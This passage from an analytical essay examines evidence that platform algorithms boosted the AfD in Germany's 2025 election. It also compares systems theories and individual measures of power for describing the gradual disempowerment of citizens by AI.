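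His best evidence comes from an audit of the platform X. In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) used posts by 436 German politicians to study what a user would see after following comparable leading politicians from every party in parliament. Behnam Shad reports that AfD politicians wrote 15.2 per cent of the posts but accounted for 37.9 per cent of the default feed. Prama and colleagues found that engagement with posts contributed to this, as did unknown factors related to party affiliation. They also found that the feed favoured both extremes of the party spectrum.

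Nieman Lab's *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025) describes another study, in which nearly three quarters of the partisan posts that TikTok and X pushed to German users favoured the AfD. But according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Politics on TikTok*, less than 4 per cent of the clips in the average feed of nearly 700 real TikTok users were explicitly political. If three quarters of those political clips also favoured the AfD, pro-AfD clips would have made up about 3 per cent of the average feed.

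It is also unclear who or what was responsible. DFRLab's *The Musk Effect* (2025) attributes the AfD's boost on X mainly to the platform's owner, Elon Musk, who promoted its politicians to his own followers, rather than to systematic manipulation of the algorithm. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The limits of the relevance of digital impacts* also considers the political influence of platform owners, not just online content. The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* reports that ordinary users did more than the party itself to make it visible on TikTok.

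These explanations call for different remedies. If Musk's own posts caused most of the boost, another owner could remove it. If the boost came from the way the platform learns from users' reactions, it would continue under any owner who kept the same design. The X audit doesn't show which explanation is right, because an owner's followers also produce engagement.

The studies also do not show that the posts changed votes. Dahl would have asked how people would have voted without the posts, and answering that requires comparing similar voters who saw different feeds. Behnam Shad concedes that systematic evidence remains limited, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that he demonstrated an effect on the result.

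Another structural theory predicts the opposite. According to the University of Bamberg's *New peer-reviewed article*, Andreas Jungherr and Ralph Schroeder expect AI to strengthen gatekeepers and push challengers out of sight, whereas Behnam Shad thinks it made a challenger prominent. Both may be right about different platforms or periods, but a general appeal to "systems" isn't enough to predict which result will occur.

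The German case is only indirectly relevant to gradual disempowerment. AI systems may have affected what voters saw, but the parties still needed their votes. At most, the case supports the part of the argument about culture.

### Comparing the descriptions

A useful description of gradual disempowerment should locate the mechanism, produce a number, show who loses and indicate what to change. The three descriptions have different strengths:

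| | Parsons | Luhmann | Agent-indexed measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating the mechanism | The state stops needing services and support | Refusal stops having consequences | The modeller has to supply it |
| Producing a number | None of its own | None of its own | Bits or attainable value |
| Showing who loses | Members of a collectivity, but not which ones | People whom organizations no longer address | Each person, if the model is good |
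| Indicating what to change | Keep the state dependent on its citizens | Keep points at which a person can stop a decision | Protect or widen each person's options |

Parsons and Luhmann are most useful for locating the mechanism. They explain why a well-paid citizen may be in a weak position, which her score of 4 bits does not show. However, Kulveit and colleagues identified the dependence on labour and taxes without using either theory. Parsons adds the distinction between what a government can do and what its members are obliged to do for it, and Luhmann adds the possibility that orders become stricter before they stop.

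Of the three approaches, only the agent-indexed measures come with a formula, but Kulveit and colleagues propose other quantities to track: labour's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These figures describe how much a society depends on people rather than how much power any one person has, so they suit the systems theories better than they suit the formulas. They are also easier to obtain than a list of every goal each citizen could attain.

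If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 40 per cent, individual measures can show what the total can't, such as which workers lost their jobs and whether they owned shares in the companies that replaced them. They can also show that a few owners have gained while nurses and drivers have lost, which an account of "the system" can easily hide.

The descriptions differ most in their implications for policy. A universal income funded by a tax on AI companies widens people's options, so it scores well on an individual measure. But by Parsons's reasoning, it makes citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Conversely, a law that reserved vaccination for human nurses would preserve some of their leverage. But if machines could give injections more safely, the law would cause more children to fall ill and narrow the range of outcomes those children could attain.

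Luhmann's theory suggests a more limited measure, which is to give citizens the right to take an automated decision to an official who can suspend it. This would help only if the official had time to understand the case and was not penalized for stopping the software. Kulveit and colleagues recommend human oversight of critical decisions, but they warn that the more such rules cost, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps.

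### Whether to use one description or both

The best argument for agent-indexed measures is that people, unlike systems, can suffer from a loss of influence. If a reform leaves a nurse unable to feed her children, she is worse off, and she can know this without a theory of the polity. An individual measure can detect her loss whether the cause was an employer, a government or a thousand separate purchases of software. Engineers can also build such a measure into a machine, whereas nobody knows how to program a machine to respect the symbolic basis of political order.

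The best argument for the systems theories is that a state's dependence on its citizens may fall long before the citizens' options do. A country could spend twenty prosperous years automating its administration, army and tax base while every citizen's score on a formal measure of power rose. By the time the government reduced their incomes, they might have no effective way to object. Someone tracking what the state needed from its citizens could have warned them while strikes were still effective.

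We can use the descriptions together to answer different questions. Before a country introduces a universal income, an investigator could ask whether citizens would still have any means of making the government pay it, and then calculate what each household would gain and what it would lose if the payments stopped. Neither answer would determine how much present comfort people should give up to keep that means of control. Citizens would have to decide this themselves, preferably while they could still influence the outcome.
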